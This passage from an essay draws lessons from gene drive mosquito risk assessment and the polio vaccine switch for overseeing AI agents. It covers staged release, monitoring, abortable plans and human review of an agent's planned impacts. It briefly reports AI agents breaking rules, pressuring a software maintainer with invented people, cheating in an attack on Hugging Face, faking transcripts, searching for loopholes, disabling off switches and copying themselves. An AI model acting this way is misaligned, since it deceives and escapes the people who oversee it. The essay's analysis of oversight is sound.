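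Connolly and colleagues began with what people want to protect, such as human health and wildlife, and wrote down each potential harm from modified mosquitoes as a chain of events. For example, the mosquitoes might spread some other disease more easily. For that to happen, they would have to pick up the germ, survive long enough to pass it on, and infect more people than ordinary mosquitoes do. If an experiment shows that one necessary step can't happen, the harm can't occur in that way. The researchers identified eight harms and 46 such pathways, and proposed an experiment, a model or a literature review to test the critical steps. More than half of the pathways ended in more disease among people or animals.

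This list is better than the polio programme's in one respect, because every worry comes with a way to investigate it before release. It is harder to know whether it is complete. *Problem formulation for gene drive mosquitoes designed to reduce malaria transmission* describes four African consultations that identified much the same pathways as an earlier workshop in Virginia, and takes this as a sign that the choice of participants had not caused either group to miss anything important. The agreement is only modest evidence, since people who use the same method may overlook the same things. Several of Connolly's team work at Imperial College London, where scientists developed the drive. They know the mosquito well but have an interest in the outcome.

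The assessment also had a limited scope. *Recommendations for environmental risk assessment of gene drive applications* leaves some concerns to other kinds of assessment because they go beyond environmental safety. One of these is presumably whether a country may release an insect that will cross into its neighbours. A village can't keep out a mosquito the way it can refuse to have its walls sprayed.

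Target Malaria, the research group behind this work, has released two strains of mosquitoes without gene drives in Burkina Faso, sterile males in 2019 and a second strain in August 2025. The government ordered the project to stop later that month. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have released gene-drive mosquitoes in the wild, so the 46 pathways remain untested outside laboratories and models.

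### Precautions for an AI agent

Target Malaria plans a staged release, starting with mosquitoes that can't spread the change. A similar approach would suit an agent with a large task, which could begin in one district with actions that are easy to reverse. But staging can itself be dangerous. GPEI withdrew the vaccine everywhere at once because a country that kept using it could have exported the virus to neighbours whose children were no longer immune. Molodecky and Sutter now suggest withdrawing the remaining types region by region, starting with Europe, the Americas and the western Pacific, where the risk is low. This would limit the damage if something went wrong, but success in Europe would be weak evidence that withdrawal would work in Nigeria. An agent could similarly behave well in an easy district and badly in a hard one, since agents in tests have broken rules when the permitted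 methods seemed to fail.

Monitoring has to continue after the task appears complete, and it has to cover the causes of harm as well as the harm itself. Egypt gives more than 95% of its children the injected polio vaccine. When type 2 poliovirus arrived in 2020, it circulated for about two years without paralysing anyone, and officials knew about it because they tested sewage instead of only counting paralysed children. For the same reason, people who supervise an AI agent should check what it is doing even when nobody has complained.

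Reserves should be large enough for a bad outcome, not just the expected one, and somebody must be able to replenish them. For an agent that runs a vaccination programme, the most important reserve might be staff. If a health ministry dismisses its planners and nurses because the agent does their work, the ministry can no longer switch the agent off without stopping the vaccinations.

AI safety researchers have also proposed abortable plans. An agent with such a plan prepares a way to stop at every stage, so that the unfinished work and the steps for stopping it together change the world as little as possible. If it used self-copying machines to paint a car, for instance, each machine would have a self-destruct button. The polio switch was not abortable in practice, because by the time its leaders had reason to reverse it, countries had destroyed much of the old vaccine and factories had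 stopped making the type 2 part. Some plans can't be made abortable at all. A gene drive that has reached the next country will keep spreading whatever its makers decide, which is a reason to demand more evidence before releasing it.

### Could people check the list?

An agent could also list the largest changes it expects to cause and ask people to approve them. People would then separate the good consequences from the bad ones, which no formula can do. The operators of an agent that cures cancer could approve the larger population and the hospitals' lost income, and the agent would minimise all other side effects.

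About ten years ago, AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated whether such checking could work. Christiano wanted the agent to learn which changes people would object to, instead of having designers define "impact" by hand. He argued that an agent able to recognise big changes could use that ability to help identify the important ones. If 1% of big changes are important, the agent can at least estimate a 1% chance that any given big change is important, and it may learn to do better. He also thought that learning from examples had a much better record than hand-written definitions.

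Yudkowsky doubted that people could check enough of an agent's planned actions to catch a catastrophic one. He imagined ten checkers who can each make four detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day. If the agent ranks a catastrophic action as only the 1,000th most worrying, nobody will look at it before the agent acts. He expected any filter strict enough to catch the disasters to produce a huge number of false alarms as well, because the agent wouldn't know enough to tell them apart. He also worried that something learned from labelled examples would fail when a more capable agent considered plans unlike those examples.

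Their numbers can be combined to estimate how quickly checkers would find the important changes. Ten checkers get through 440 items a day. If 1% of a list of 1,000 big changes are important, checkers who read it in random order would expect to find four or five of the ten important ones on the first day. They could wait until they had read the whole list, in less than three days, but a campaign that lasts for years would keep adding items. To find the important changes sooner, they need a good ranking, and the two men disagreed about whether an agent could learn to produce one.

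Developments since then partly support Christiano, since language models have learned a great deal about what people find objectionable without anyone having to define it. However, an agent can know that people would object and go ahead anyway. This may have happened in the British test, when agents invented people to pressure a software maintainer. An agent that seeks approval also has a reason to describe its plans in a way that gets the checkers to approve them.

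A short list of conditions isn't enough either. The leaders of the polio eradication program had only about a dozen to check before switching oral vaccines in 2016, and they approved the switch even though they could see that the injected vaccine was in short supply. It would help to decide beforehand what happens if a condition isn't met, and to have someone with no stake in the schedule make the decision.

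### Do AI systems belong in the same class?

These precautions come from programmes run by people and may not transfer to AI tasks. The comparison seems strongest for the effects of success, since a child who survives malaria will need food and a school no matter who or what ended the disease. It is weaker for attempts to control the intervention, because those depend on who or what carries it out.

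One difference is that side effects can develop much faster in AI tasks. Type 2 polio took about three years to spread out of control, so a review every three months could have caught it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found a way to cheat within four hours.

AI systems may also make fewer independent decisions. After the polio switch, Pakistan and Syria kept closely to the original guidelines on outbreaks and stopped theirs, while other countries did less and failed. This variety limited the damage and showed what worked. If copies of one model ran the response in every country, they might all make the same mistake in the same week. (Human programmes can be tightly coupled too, as the 155 countries that changed vaccines in a single fortnight were.)

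A third difference is that an agent may search for loopholes. If its designers forbid the plan that scores best, the next best may be a nearly identical plan that the rule doesn't cover, and a more capable agent will find more of these. Mosquitoes also got around DDT, but only through random mutation and natural selection over many generations, whereas an agent can read the rule and plan around it.

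An AI system may also resist being stopped, as some simple agents have done by disabling their off switch. Human institutions resist ending failing programmes too, and the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) took more than seven years to commission a formal evaluation. But governments and donors could always cut GPEI's budget, whereas an AI system might copy itself to someone else's computers.

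There are good arguments on the other side. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety rules and slow-moving organisations will limit how fast AI can affect anything important. One of their examples is a program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what the doctor already knew. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that new knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies won't allow anyone to speed up without limit.

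This argument is convincing for an agent that works through approved channels. To end a disease, it would need clinical trials, factories and millions of people willing to take a vaccine, and each of these would give people time to notice a problem. The argument is much weaker for an agent that goes outside those channels, since the attack on Hugging Face required nobody's permission. It also stops applying once something that spreads by itself, such as a gene drive, has been released.

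AI might predict side effects better than past planners did, given how well recent models forecast the results of experiments. In the polio case, the experts forecast the virus fairly well, but the planners needed a forecast of which provinces would run poor campaigns and which officials would wait for a better vaccine. A model might well have helped with that, but its warnings would have made little difference if the leaders had treated them as they treated their own unmet conditions.

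Finally, people can watch an agent more closely than they could watch a health campaign. A computer can record every command an agent gives, and other programs can read the record within seconds, whereas polio samples in several African countries often took more than three months to produce a warning. This helps only if the record is genuine, and some of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were fake. Even a perfect record covers only what the agent did, so somebody would still have to take samples to find out how its actions affected children's immunity or the water table.
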